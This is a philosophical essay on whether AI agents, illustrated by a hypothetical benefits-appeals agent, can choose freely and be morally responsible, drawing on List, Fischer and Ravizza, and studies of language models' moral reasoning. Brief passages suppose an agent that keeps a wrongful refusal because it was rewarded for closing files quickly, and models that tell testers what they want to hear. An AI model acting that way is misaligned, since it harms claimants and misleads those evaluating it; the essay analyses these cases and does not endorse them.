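Motivation is the most doubtful part of the list. Rousse wants a system to resolve conflicts because it is oriented towards the truth, not because a particular answer will please the user. He describes the six capacities as elements of "giving a damn" (the philosopher John Haugeland's phrase) about what is true. Yet he also considers that a system without experience might have the competence these capacities involve and still be unable to give a damn. These two remarks are hard to reconcile. If caring is part of the competence, such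 a system would not fully have it, and otherwise a program might be able to answer for its claims without caring about them.

Engineers can still influence what a program does when it finds a conflict. If they rewarded the appeals agent for closing files quickly, it might leave its refusal in place even after detecting that the discharge letter contradicted it.

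## Whether a programmed system can choose

An agent seems to have chosen badly if it upholds a refusal after finding that the discharge letter contradicts it. But the agent's parameters, its instructions, the claimant's file and a few random numbers together determine every word it writes, so it may seem to have had no choice.

The philosopher Christian List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, thinks this conclusion is too quick. He holds that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

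- Intentional agency: it pursues goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- Alternative possibilities: more than one course of action is open to it.
- Causal control: its own beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

List takes these conditions from everyday practice. To distinguish a planned crime from harm done by a sleepwalker, a judge asks whether the person was acting on his intentions and could have done something else, not whether he could break the laws of nature or controlled everything that formed his character. One can also ask the first two questions about a machine.

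Many compatibilists would drop the requirement that an agent have alternatives, as Harry Frankfurt did in 1969. List keeps it because he thinks a capacity to act without real alternatives is too weak to count as free will. He therefore has to show that a system can have alternatives even if its physical or computational states allow only one outcome.

### The intentional stance

To decide whether something is an agent, List borrows the idea of the "intentional stance" from the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Taking this stance means explaining and predicting something's behaviour by assuming that it has beliefs and goals and acts sensibly on them. *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* gives the example of one taxi driver who takes List to Victoria Station and another who takes him to King's Cross the next day. A physicist could hardly say what the two journeys have in common, but we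 can easily say that each driver understood where the passenger wanted to go and meant to take him there.

By Dennett's definition, anything that is "usefully and voluminously predictable" in this way is an intentional system. List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a successful explanation as evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but is not the ability itself.

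List also puts more weight on alternatives. Dennett used Martin Luther's "Here I stand; I can do no other" as an example of a free choice made without alternatives. On List's reading, Luther could have withdrawn his criticism of the Church, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

List would attribute free will to a system only where viewing it as a choosing agent explains its behaviour clearly better than any alternative. He therefore doesn't think a thermostat has free will. One could say that it turns on the heating because it "believes" the room is too cold, but a mechanical explanation works just as well. He takes the same view of a simple chess computer, whose program assigns one move to each position.

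The appeals agent is a better candidate than the chess computer. Saying that it took the delay to be unexcused explains its refusal far more usefully than listing billions of numbers. Critics object that language models answer inconsistently when a question is reworded, which suggests that they have no stable beliefs. List cites Levinstein and Herrmann's reply that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so training could produce them even though nobody asked for them. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark, who in 2023 found individual units inside language models that track places and dates reliably across differently worded prompts. That is some evidence of an internal map, but much too little to show that a model has a settled view about a claimant's excuse.

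### Four states and two actions

In *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, List (2012) explains how alternatives can exist in a deterministic world. He defines a history as a sequence of states over time. A system is deterministic if any two of its possible histories that are the same up to some moment are also the same from then on.

Suppose a clerk has read the hospital patient's appeal but hasn't made up his mind. Call his state U, described in terms of his beliefs, aims and surroundings. Many arrangements of his brain cells would put him in U. The table shows four of them and what the laws of physics make him do next in each case. His past beliefs, aims and surroundings are the same in all four.

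| Physical state | Agent-level state | Action |
|---|---|---|
| p1 | U | accepts the appeal |
| p2 | U | accepts the appeal |
| p3 | U | refuses the appeal |
| p4 | U | refuses the appeal |

If the clerk's brain is in p3, the laws of physics allow only a refusal. But U by itself is compatible with either action. List represents this with a mapping σ from physical states to agent-level states, so that σ(p1) = σ(p2) = σ(p3) = σ(p4) = U. The agent-level state can't change unless the physical state changes, but the agent-level history branches at U even though the physical histories never branch. List calls both actions "agentially possible" for the clerk. He finds the freedom to act otherwise within nature, at a less detailed level of description, whereas Kant had put it outside nature.

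The same reasoning applies to a language model. The program that picks its words usually relies on random-looking numbers that a formula generates from a starting number, called the seed. With the same seed, file and computing set-up, the agent should write the same letter every time. Suppose it accepts the appeal under seeds 1 and 2 and refuses it under seeds 3 and 4. If engineers fix the seed at 3, the computation can only end in a refusal. But the seed isn't one of the agent's beliefs or goals, which are the same under all four seeds when it starts work. By List's definition, the agent could still have accepted the appeal.

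The argument doesn't depend on random numbers. A program that always picked the most likely word might still respond differently to two wordings of the same medical fact. If the agent would have the same beliefs and goals under either wording, two actions would again be possible for it. Porter (2024), in *Moral Agency in Silico*, ascribes a compatibilist kind of free will to such a program for a different reason. Porter set a language model's randomness to zero so that its output would be fully determined, and credited it with free will because it adjusted its answers to moral dilemmas when given new information.

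### Whether the alternatives are real

One might object that U looks open only because it leaves out whether the clerk's brain is in p1 or p3. List replies that this only repeats that the physical level is deterministic. Sciences such as economics explain what people do by the options they have, and he thinks we should take the options in our best theories to be as real as the other things those theories describe. Unemployment doesn't appear in quantum mechanics, but nobody concludes that it is an illusion.

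Other philosophers argue that the physical facts still matter. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, builds a probabilistic model on assumptions that List's view requires and argues that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise even at the level of agents. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses the "atomic slit case" example to argue that physical details can affect what an agent is able to do.

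A software fault shows why such details can matter. Suppose a bug prevents the agent from accepting any appeal whose file number ends in seven, and the hospital patient's file is one of them. The agent's beliefs and goals don't include the bug, but it would be strange to say that it could have accepted her appeal. List could count working tools as part of the agent's situation, but he would then need a reason to include the bug and leave out the seed. For people, he can leave such decisions to psychology and economics, but there is no comparably established science of artificial agents.

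### Why a coin does not choose

A tossed coin also has two possible outcomes under a coarse description. Its exact speed and spin determine how it lands, but the description "someone tossed a coin" is compatible with both heads and tails. Coins do not make choices, so having two possible outcomes in this sense is not enough for a choice.

List answers that having alternatives is only one of his three conditions, and that a coin has no goals and no intentions to control how it lands. He also distinguishes randomness from having options, since an option is something an agent could do, even if it certainly won't. List dislikes alcohol and always orders a soft drink, so his friends can predict his order, but he could order wine. On his account, an action is a responsible choice and not luck if the agent endorses it and chooses it on that basis, could have done something else, and acts because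 of its intention. This last condition means that the agent would have acted differently without the intention, and that the same intention would have led to the same action in similar circumstances.

This resolves the coin example but raises a problem for the agent with the four seeds. The seeds gave the agent its alternatives, but they also determine which one it takes. The agent starts with the same beliefs and goals under all four seeds, so those beliefs and goals can't explain why it refuses under seed 3 and accepts under seed 1. If nothing else is involved, the refusal is a matter of luck, even though the agent has goals.

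The agent might still gain control as it works through the file. Suppose it writes in its intermediate steps that eleven free days were enough, and from then on it refuses under almost every seed. Suppose also that it would have accepted under almost every seed if it had written that they were not enough. What it writes then works much like an intention, because the decision depends on it. Chance helped form that intention, but the same may be true of a clerk who finds a case evenly balanced.

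Engineers could test for this kind of control by running the file under many seeds, then changing only the agent's beliefs about the discharge letter and running it again. If the share of refusals hardly changed, those beliefs would not be controlling the agent's decision. Control could also vary between decisions, so an agent might choose in some cases and produce nearly random results in others.

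### Martela on agents that already exist

List offers a way of assessing AI systems but doesn't claim that any present system has free will. In 2025, the Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela claimed that some do. According to Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will*, he examined two agents built on language models and found that generative AI meets all three conditions. One agent, Voyager, plays the video game Minecraft. The other, Spitenik, is a fictional killer drone to which he gave the cognitive functions of today's unmanned aircraft.

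A fictional drone can show what meeting the conditions would look like, but it is not evidence that any real machine meets them. Voyager is better evidence, because people can observe what it does. If its goals explain its play better than its code does, that supports treating it as an agent. It is harder to establish whether its internal states control its actions, which requires changing those states and seeing whether its behaviour changes to match. List finds Martela's approach broadly consistent with his own but dislikes the label "functional free will", because it suggests a lesser version of some physical free will. On List's view, free will is never a physical property, even in people.

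In 2018 the ethicist Sven Nyholm raised a different doubt, arguing that machines don't act independently because people start, supervise and manage what they do. He said we should see their agency as part of a collaboration with people. List replies that a system may be an agent only while it is working, just as a hibernating animal's agency is dormant. The appeals agent does nothing until a file arrives, but a clerk may also do no casework until then.

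### Sampling and owning an output

Joseph Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack the kind of free will that matters for responsibility. His argument has four premises:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Such an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and must be able to take its actions as its own.
3. Being this kind of agent is the free will that responsibility requires.
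4. Systems built on transformers have neither the thoughts nor the ability.

Keshet concludes that we cannot hold these systems morally responsible. To illustrate meaning, he describes someone who sees a dog in a yard and thinks "There is a dog in the yard". The thought is about the dog for that person, who is mistaken if there is no dog. A thermometer reading, by contrast, means nothing to the thermometer.

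When a program picks a language model's next word at random, a different pick might turn a refusal into an acceptance, but picking this way involves neither weighing the two nor committing to the result. Keshet writes that "randomness introduces indeterminacy, not authorship". He applies the same point to models that generate several lines of reasoning and return the most common answer, because counting answers isn't the same as recognising one as better supported. A model may produce a statement that people ought to keep their promises in one conversation and a justification for breaking them in another, without treating either as binding.

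Keshet is right that sampling isn't choosing, and List could agree, since he also denies that having several possible outcomes is enough for choice. The question is whether the system around the sampling chooses. Keshet's description of training doesn't settle this. He says that models learn by predicting text written by people and that sampling plays no part in training, but he leaves out the later stage, which relies on scores for the model's own answers. Those answers therefore help to shape what the model does later, though this doesn't prove that the model owns them.

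If the argument that a model owns nothing relied only on how the model's parts work, it would apply equally to the clerk. A neuroscientist could describe the clerk's brain as billions of cells, each of which receives signals and fires with some probability. None of those cells endorses a refusal or takes responsibility for it. Dennett made a similar point when he wrote that people are made of "mindless robots and nothing else", by which he meant their cells.

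Keshet can avoid this conclusion, because he allows that thoughts with a meaning of their own may be physical. But he needs to say what brains have that transformers lack. He suggests that people's words get their meaning from perceiving and acting in the world, while a model trained only on text relates words only to other words. He thinks models that also take in images or sound still rely too heavily on text. He adds that a model has no unified point of view from which to endorse or disown what it produces.

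These differences would count against language models but not brains, but they don't follow from the fact that models sample their outputs. Engineers might reduce them by giving an agent better access to the world, or by having it record its rulings and reconsider those that conflict. Keshet could reply that a ruling would still mean nothing to such an agent. He gives no way to test this, and relies mostly on the lack of evidence that rulings mean anything to it. That is a good reason not to treat present systems as responsible, but it doesn't establish his claim that the architecture rules responsibility out.

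Even if the appeals agent met all three of List's conditions, the claimant might not be able to fairly blame it. List holds that free will is necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient. Great apes plausibly have free will in his sense, but he thinks non-human animals largely lack the capacity for moral thought that responsibility also requires. The agent might likewise choose to refuse the appeal, with full control over its decision, without understanding that it had treated the claimant unfairly.

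## How reasons-responsiveness works as a test of responsibility

List requires alternatives for free will, but Harry Frankfurt argued that responsibility doesn't need them. In his example, Black wants Jones to perform a certain action and is ready to take control of Jones's brain if Jones shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones performs the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but Black's unused plan hardly seems to excuse him.

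The appeals agent could be in a similar position. Suppose a bug in the program that sends out its letters turns every acceptance into a refusal. The hospital patient would have received a refusal whatever the agent decided. But the agent did decide to refuse her appeal, so the bug made no difference. If the agent can answer for any of its refusals, the bug doesn't excuse this one.

Some critics reply that Jones did have an alternative, because he could at least have shown the sign that Black was waiting for, such as a blush. In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, the American philosopher John Martin Fischer (2006) asks us to suppose that someone is not responsible because he has no alternatives. Fischer finds it hard to believe that the person would become responsible just because he might have blushed involuntarily. He compares this idea to alchemy, though he admits that his argument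 isn't decisive.

Other critics ask how reliable the sign is. If it guarantees what Jones will decide, something settled his decision before he made it, and incompatibilists will deny that he is responsible. If it doesn't, Jones could still decide the other way before Black stops him. Fischer accepts that Frankfurt's case alone can't defeat incompatibilism, and he relies on further arguments that determinism doesn't threaten responsibility in any other way.

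Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed a theory of responsibility from such cases in their 1998 book *Responsibility and Control*. Because of Black, Jones would have done the same thing however good his reasons against it. But Jones's own deliberation produced the action, and it might have led him to decide differently if he had had better reasons against it. Fischer and Ravizza therefore test the process that produced the action, which they call its "mechanism", and ignore anything that could have interfered but didn't. Someone has what they call guidance control if his action comes from a process that is his own and responds suitably to reasons.

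### Weak, moderate and strong responsiveness

The test keeps the process fixed and varies the situation. Let S be the set of possible situations in which the same process runs and there is sufficient reason to act differently. For each situation in S, we can ask whether the agent recognises that reason, which is a matter of receptivity, and whether it acts on the reason, which is a matter of reactivity. There are three standards:

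- Weak responsiveness: in at least one situation in S, the agent recognises the reason and acts on it.
- Strong responsiveness: in every situation in S, the agent recognises the reason and acts on it. Fischer and Ravizza's own version covers only the situations most like the actual one.
- Moderate responsiveness: across S, the agent recognises reasons in an understandable pattern, some of the reasons it recognises are moral, and it acts on a sufficient reason in at least one situation.

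Strong responsiveness is too strict a test of responsibility. Suppose a clerk knows that he ought to accept an appeal but refuses it out of laziness. The actual situation is then in S, and he has failed to act on the reason. If responsibility required strong responsiveness, nobody who acted against a sufficient reason could be responsible for doing so.

In their chapter *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, Fischer and Ravizza recall that weak responsiveness was their first approximation of the test. People who respond to reasons erratically can pass it. A clerk who treated illness as an excuse only if it was malaria would pass, because he would accept an appeal from a malaria patient.

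*Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility* (Coates and Swenson, 2012) adapts an example about Super Bowl tickets. Eric sees a price of $1,000 as a reason not to buy a ticket, but sees no such reason in a price of $1,001, $2,000 or $5,000. He doesn't seem to understand what is wrong with paying $1,000. Moderate responsiveness excludes him because it requires the reasons he recognises to fit a pattern that an outsider who knew his values and beliefs could understand.

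### Ten versions of the appeal

Suppose engineers give the appeals agent ten altered versions of the hospital patient's file without changing the agent's model, instructions or tools. In each version, the patient has a sufficient excuse for appealing on day fifty-one. Suppose also that we know in which versions the agent recognises the excuse.

| Why the appeal was late | Recognises the excuse | Accepts the appeal |
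|---|---|---|
| In hospital, days 1 to 45 | Yes | Yes |
| In hospital, days 4 to 45 | Yes | Yes |
| In hospital, days 8 to 45 | Yes | No |
| In hospital, days 10 to 45 | Yes | No |
| The department sent its decision to the wrong address | Yes | Yes |
| A flood destroyed her home on day 2 | Yes | Yes |
| Police detained her by mistake, days 2 to 48 | Yes | Yes |
| The carer who handled her letters died on day 3 | Yes | No |
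| She was with her dying mother, days 1 to 48 | No | No |
| She was with her critically ill son, days 1 to 48 | No | No |

The agent recognises the excuse in eight versions and acts on it in five of those. It is weakly responsive, since accepting even one appeal would be enough, but it isn't strongly responsive, because it refuses five other appeals that it should accept.

Whether the agent is moderately responsive depends on which excuses it misses. The two it misses in the table both concern a relative's illness. An outsider could understand this pattern, in which the agent takes account of what happens to the claimant herself but not of her duties to other people. If it had instead recognised both family cases and missed the hospital stays beginning on days four and eight, it would still have recognised eight excuses. But it would have made a mistake like Eric's about the tickets, because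 it would have accepted a stay from day ten as an excuse while missing the better excuse of a stay from day four.

The agent must also recognise some moral reasons. The version in which the department made a mistake with the address could supply one, because it would be unfair to penalise the claimant for that mistake. But the agent would have to recognise the unfairness, not merely match the case to an item in its guidance.

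If an agent is tested on ten versions of a case, one failure is enough to show that it isn't strongly responsive, but ten successes would not show that it is, because it might fail in an eleventh. Likewise, ten refusals would not prove that it never acts on a sufficient reason.

A single acceptance may also be due to luck. Suppose an agent accepts 5 per cent of appeals at random. The chance that it accepts at least one out of ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Repeated runs with and without the excuse would show whether the excuse affects how often the agent accepts.

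### When is it still the same process?

These results depend on what the engineers keep fixed. If the process includes the exact file and the random numbers behind each word, it can only produce the same refusal, so it does not respond to reasons. If it includes every future version of the model, an improvement next year could make today's refusal look responsive. Neither result helps the claimant assess the agent that refused her.

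Changes to the instructions are harder to classify. Suppose an official adds the sentence "Serious illness is a good reason for delay", and the agent then accepts the appeal. The official may have given the same process a new reason, as a manager does when she explains a rule to a clerk, or he may have replaced the process with another. We can't tell which from how the model is built, because it receives both the instructions and the discharge letter as text. An update that changes the model's parameters looks more like a replacement, but people's brains also change as they learn.

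The claimant wants to know whether the system that refused her would have taken a good excuse into account. For that purpose, it is probably best to hold fixed everything the department had in service at the time and vary only the facts of the case. A fault that stopped the agent from reading her discharge letter would then count as part of the process that produced the refusal, while a fault in the program that sends letters would not if the agent had already refused.

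The philosopher Carl Ginet suggested avoiding the problem by testing the agent instead of a mechanism. We would ask whether the person, as she actually was at the time, would have recognised and acted on a suitable range of reasons. Fischer liked the idea but suspected that the same problem would return, because we would still have to say which features make up "the agent as he actually was". His suspicion seems right, and for the appeals agent the disputed feature would again be the instructions.

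### Mele's agoraphobic

The philosopher Alfred Mele argued that reacting to a sufficient reason in only one possible situation is not enough for responsibility. His character Fred fears open spaces so much that he hasn't left his house in ten years, whatever his family offers him, and he misses his daughter's wedding. He would have gone if his house had been on fire that day, because he fears fire even more than leaving home. Fred recognises his reasons for going and would act on a sufficient reason in at least one situation, so he seems to pass the test of moderate responsiveness. But Mele doubts that he is responsible for staying at home.

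Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, answer that Fred is responsible but not blameworthy. They point out that people can be responsible for actions that deserve neither praise nor blame. They also want to distinguish Fred from someone with a literally irresistible urge or someone whose brain a manipulator controls, since neither would leave even in a fire.

Fred does differ from the manipulated person, but the difficulty remains in another form. We are reluctant to blame Fred because he has so little control over whether he leaves the house, and the test was meant to measure that control.

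Fischer and Ravizza also defend the principle that "reactivity is all of a piece". They think a process that can react to one sufficient reason can react to any other, though some may be much harder to act on. Fred's flight from the fire would then show that he could also have left for the wedding. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) disputes this. It argues from the agency of psychopaths that the capacity to recognise reasons divides into at least two systems, and that the capacity to act on them does too.

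The principle is even less plausible for software. Suppose the appeals agent accepts only the claimant whom the police detained by mistake. It may do so because its engineers added a line of code that accepts any appeal with a police record attached, so the acceptance would not show that the agent could act on a hospital stay. Fischer and Ravizza could say that the added line is a separate mechanism, but they would then need a rule for telling mechanisms apart.

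By 2006 Fischer was willing to strengthen the requirement. He suggested "spheres of responsiveness", so that reactions in remote situations, such as the fire, might not be enough for responsibility, but he did not say where the boundary would lie. Michael McKenna had proposed in 2005 that the agent must react to reasons in more than one situation, though over a narrower range than that in which it recognises them. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* goes further, arguing that responsibility requires much more control than Fischer and Ravizza's view demands.

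### Responsibility by degrees

Coates and Swenson keep a minimum standard but let responsibility vary above it. In their example, Marcia and Thomas each promise to collect a friend from the airport and fail to turn up. Marcia is depressed and can't get off the couch. Thomas prefers to watch a film he has already seen many times. Both know they ought to go, and both would leave home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars, so both meet the minimum, but Thomas seems more blameworthy.

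Coates and Swenson explain this by how much would have to change for Thomas or Marcia to go to the airport or act on some other sufficient reason. A duller film might be enough for Thomas, while Marcia would need something as drastic as the fire. To compare such changes, Coates and Swenson use the philosopher David Lewis's idea of similarity between possible worlds. A world with one more blade of grass is very similar to ours, unlike one in which gravity briefly fails. To judge how responsible someone is, they consider the world most like ours in which the process that actually led to the person's action reacts to a sufficient reason. The more similar that world is to ours, the more responsible the person is.

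Coates and Swenson grade receptivity separately. In their example, Alexandra, aged fourteen, and Davis, aged thirty-seven, rob different shops, and each would have held back if they had noticed the security cameras. Alexandra is still less responsible, because she is sensitive to fewer moral reasons and applies them less consistently. Coates and Swenson suspect that other reasons-based theories of responsibility, including those of Susan Wolf, R. Jay Wallace and Dana Nelkin, could allow for degrees in a similar way.

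On this account, the number of excuses an agent acts on matters less than how far each one is from the actual case. The appeals agent is fairly reactive if it would have accepted the appeal had the ambulance come on day ten instead of day twelve, and much less so if it would have accepted only on a judge's order. Engineers could look for the smallest change that reverses a refusal, but they couldn't measure its size by counting words. Replacing "ward" with "unit" changes one word but gives the agent no new reason, so if that reversed the refusal, the agent would be reacting to the wording and not to the excuse.

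The comparison between Marcia and Thomas also depends on what counts as the same process. Coates and Swenson treat Marcia's depression as part of the process and keep it fixed, but they allow Thomas's laziness to vary. If her depression could vary too, a world where Marcia is slightly less depressed and keeps her promise might be as close to the actual world as one where Thomas is slightly less lazy. Coates and Swenson could reply that laziness is a passing mood and depression is a lasting condition. Applying the test to the appeals agent would require a similar distinction between passing features of the system, such as a misleading note in its memory, and lasting ones.

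An agent's responsibility can also depend on how it became less sensitive to reasons. Coates and Swenson think that a racist who has dulled his own sensitivity to reasons by repeatedly choosing to think hateful thoughts is not much less responsible for his later conduct. The appeals agent didn't choose the training that made it overlook some excuses, so it could not be responsible on the ground that it had dulled its own sensitivity.

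### Fleig-Goldstein's alternative for machines

Brendan Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, doubts that we can apply reasons-responsiveness theories to AI systems as they stand. He says it is unclear how to identify the mechanisms behind a system's actions or tell whether they are sensitive to reasons.

Most of his argument concerns mental states. Researchers have built probes meant to read a language model's beliefs from its internal numbers, but these can fail after a change as simple as adding "not" to a sentence. The probabilities a model gives to its next words can't replace such probes, because they measure what it is likely to say, and a system with goals besides telling the truth may say things it does not believe.

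This is a smaller problem for Fischer and Ravizza's test than it may seem, because engineers can see which appeals the agent accepts without identifying anything inside it. But they can't see directly whether it recognised an excuse and refused anyway, as it does in three of the ten versions, so it is hard to separate its receptivity from its reactivity. Marcia can tell her friend that she knew she ought to come, but if the agent wrote something similar, that would be weaker evidence.

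Fleig-Goldstein proposes to test for commitment instead. He calls a system "resource-rational" if it does as well at a goal as its constraints allow. A constraint is any physical fact about the system that makes a task harder for it, such as limited memory or misleading text in its prompt. The system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards the goal if it remains resource-rational when someone changes those constraints. He argues that this capacity is both necessary and sufficient for being committed to a norm, and that a system can be accountable if its commitments to the relevant norms are strong enough.

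Suppose the appeals agent normally reads each file from beginning to end, and engineers halve the amount of text it can take in at once. If it keeps reading this way, it may never reach the discharge letter. An agent with the meta-reflective capacity would change its method, perhaps by searching for medical documents first. If the engineers then doubled the limit, it would use the extra room to check more of the evidence.

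Commitments come in degrees on this account. Some vegans would eat meat if they were starving on a desert island, and others would not. Fleig-Goldstein calls one system more committed than another if the constraints that defeat it are a proper subset of those that defeat the other. An agent that fails only when its memory is short is therefore more committed than one that also fails when an official's note is misleading. If one agent fails only with a short memory and another only with misleading notes, neither is more committed than the other.

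Under this approach, Fleig-Goldstein treats a new prompt as a change in the constraints on the same system, and sets aside changes to the model's training. He compares this to testing an adult's commitments by changing her circumstances rather than her upbringing. He credits GPT-4 with a limited commitment to the norms of reasoning because, unlike GPT-3, it did not give in when a user insisted that 3 + 3 = 7.

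Fleig-Goldstein then sorts constraints by how we should judge the failures they cause. A driver who misses a speed-limit sign while avoiding a dangerous car has an excuse. A driver who misses it because she is upset about work deserves a ticket, but her failure is forgivable. A driver who repeatedly drives drunk isn't competent and should lose her licence. He suggests that the category depends partly on whether someone can improve. We excuse limits that nobody could reasonably overcome and forgive those that people can overcome with effort. People or systems that can't improve enough lose their standing as competent agents.

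But an inability to improve can fall on either side of this division. If the appeals agent can't stop overlooking letters at the end of long files, that might excuse it, as we excuse imperfect human memory, or it might show that the agent is unfit for the job. The answer seems to depend on how much the job requires noticing such letters. Fleig-Goldstein allows that social convention may settle where some of these lines fall. He also denies that a competent agent can be beyond reform. If the agent kept refusing the hospital patient for the same reason after she had pointed to her letter, he would call it incompetent, and the department would have grounds to withdraw it but not to blame it.

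Critics may think this makes commitment too easy to have. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a toaster that ordered bread whenever it ran out would be committed to making toast, though too weakly to be responsible for anything. A more serious difficulty is that the tester chooses the goal and must know what the best possible performance would be. The best performance is easier to identify in chess than for late appeals, where people disagree about what is fair.

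The test also does not show why a system pursues the goal. Fleig-Goldstein says that a system that recycled only to deceive people about its virtue would still have a limited commitment to recycling. Likewise, the appeals agent might keep finding discharge letters and deciding appeals fairly under every constraint engineers imposed, but only because fair decisions protect the department from complaints.

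## How well language models respond to reasons

An appeals agent can correctly accept the hospital patient's late appeal without treating her thirty-three days on a ward as a reason to do so. It might accept every appeal, or every file that contains the word "hospital", or it might be repeating a similar ruling from its training text. A correct verdict therefore doesn't show that the agent recognised the reason, that it would have decided differently without it, or that the reason given in its letter is why it accepted the appeal.

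### What would count as evidence

Researchers can test receptivity by changing one relevant fact and checking whether the agent notices. If the claimant had spent days twelve to forty-five on holiday, the agent should no longer list her absence as a reason in her favour. Changing an irrelevant fact, such as the name of the ward, should not change the agent's list of reasons.

A test of reactivity makes the same changes but measures what the agent decides or does. An agent recognises a reason without acting on it if, for example, it always lists the hospital stay in the claimant's favour but refuses her claim whether or not she was in hospital.

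Engineers can test whether the agent acted for its stated reason by changing the fact it cited. Suppose its letter says that the eleven free days she had before the ambulance came were long enough to appeal. Engineers could move the ambulance to day one, leaving her no free days. If the agent still refused her and wrote a fluent letter, the eleven days were probably not why it refused her the first time.

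### Telling competence from imitation

Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and their co-authors distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026). A model performs well if it produces morally appropriate outputs, and it is competent if it produces them because of morally relevant considerations. They think evidence of competence would help people predict how a model will behave and decide how far to trust it.

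A model could do well on moral tests just by imitating its training text. According to UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site that interviewed the paper's co-author Joshua May, models have essentially memorised the internet, including the standard moral test questions and the commentary on them. The co-authors therefore recommend new questions to catch a model that guesses what people want to hear. They also want testers to vary each scenario in many ways, some morally relevant and some not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but may be fine before a surprise party, while whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday doesn't matter. May doesn't believe that current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

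Few existing tests come close to this standard. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 evaluations of language models published between 2020 and 2025. Fifty-two compared the models' verdicts with a reference answer, often crowdsourced or supplied by experts. Only 28 checked whether verdicts were consistent across similar cases or repeated questions, and only 10 assessed whether they were reasonable. Reasonableness seems the better measure for the hospital patient's appeal, since sensible people could disagree about whether eleven days were enough.

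Almost all of the 69 evaluations also used scenarios that already picked out the morally relevant features. The survey counted one that gave models raw information and left them to find what mattered, and three that tested whether a model could recognize that it needed more information. A clerk needs both abilities when a long file contains a doubtful discharge letter.

### Picking out what matters

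Irrelevant details seem to make language models' moral judgements worse. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found that six models generally did better than lay people on standard moral scenarios, but that several did worse than people when the relevant features were hidden among irrelevant details.

Models also had disappointing results on MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral dilemmas published in 2025. Professional philosophers wrote a marking scheme for each dilemma, listing the points a good analysis should cover, and even the strongest models' answers missed many of them. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, object that the philosophers listed considerations while the models wrote open-ended answers, which need not mention everything relevant. So they asked models to write marking schemes too, and had another model check how many of the philosophers'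 points appeared in them. The table gives the results for 100 dilemmas, as percentages weighted by each point's importance.

| Model | Philosophers' points in the model's open-ended answer | Philosophers' points in its marking scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70.9 | 89.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.2 | 88.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.9 | 83.6 |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 53.5 | 86.2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 54.1 | 85.7 |
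| Qwen 2.5 7B | 58.4 | 83.1 |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 54.4 | 81.2 |

Models can evidently list most of the considerations that philosophers list, and they add others. In a further comparison of eleven models on 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 5,748 points that only the models had made and 2,542 that only the philosophers had made. They also found that about 44 per cent of the philosophers' marking schemes didn't meet MoReBench's own requirement of generality. Rewriting those schemes raised the models' original scores by an average of 18.4 points.

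The results for the small models make the high figures less impressive. LLaMA 3.1 8B, which is tiny by current standards, nearly matches Claude Opus 4.6 at listing considerations but falls far behind it in open-ended answers. Listing may therefore be the easier task, since training text contains many discussions of what matters in familiar kinds of dilemma. Stronger models seem to differ from weaker ones more in how well they use the considerations than in how well they list them. An appeals agent could list the hospital stay, the eleven free days and the need for final decisions, and still weigh them badly.

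Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Can language models reconstruct a moral argument?*, tested something closer to reasoning. They took arguments from three encyclopedia articles on moral theories and asked twelve models to supply either the missing conclusion or the missing premises. They scored each answer by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the model's claims that were right, with recall R, the share of the right claims that it found:

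F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

All twelve scored between 0.39 and 0.51, out of a possible 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro came top and DeepSeek R1 came last.

Much of the shortfall came from how the models set out their answers. Suppose an argument has one conclusion and a model gives four, including the right one. Its recall is 1 and its precision is 0.25, so its F1 is 0.4. Models also lost points by splitting a claim such as "deception and breaking promises are wrong" into two correct halves, because the grading model looked for a single match.

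In follow-up tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kierans and colleagues told the models how many premises to find. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's score on those questions from 0.51 to 0.66. With the format that suited it best, each of the five models scored between 0.65 and 0.68. These scores are optimistic because the researchers chose the formats after seeing the results. When every model used the same improved format, the average rose from 0.51 to 0.58.

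Neither the low scores nor the higher ones are therefore strong evidence about whether models can reason about morality. When the researchers removed the encyclopedia passage and left only the premises, scores hardly fell and often rose. The models apparently knew these arguments already, which is the problem with imitation that the *Nature* paper describes. Nobody has measured how well people do on the test. Recovering a published argument also doesn't show that a model could apply a moral principle to a new case, such as a claimant whose carer died.

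### Changing the wording but not the case

If an agent responds to reasons, morally irrelevant material shouldn't change its verdict. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) describes an experiment with 60 emotional images and short stories unrelated to the moral question. Adding them shifted models' judgements by over 30 per cent, even in cases with a clear answer. In the appeals office, this would be like refusing the hospital patient because the previous file told a sad story about someone else.

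Human judgement is unstable too. The paper cites research in which background noise or the smell of cinnamon rolls affected people's moral judgements. Instability in models' judgements counts against their being strongly reasons-responsive, but people would also fail that standard.

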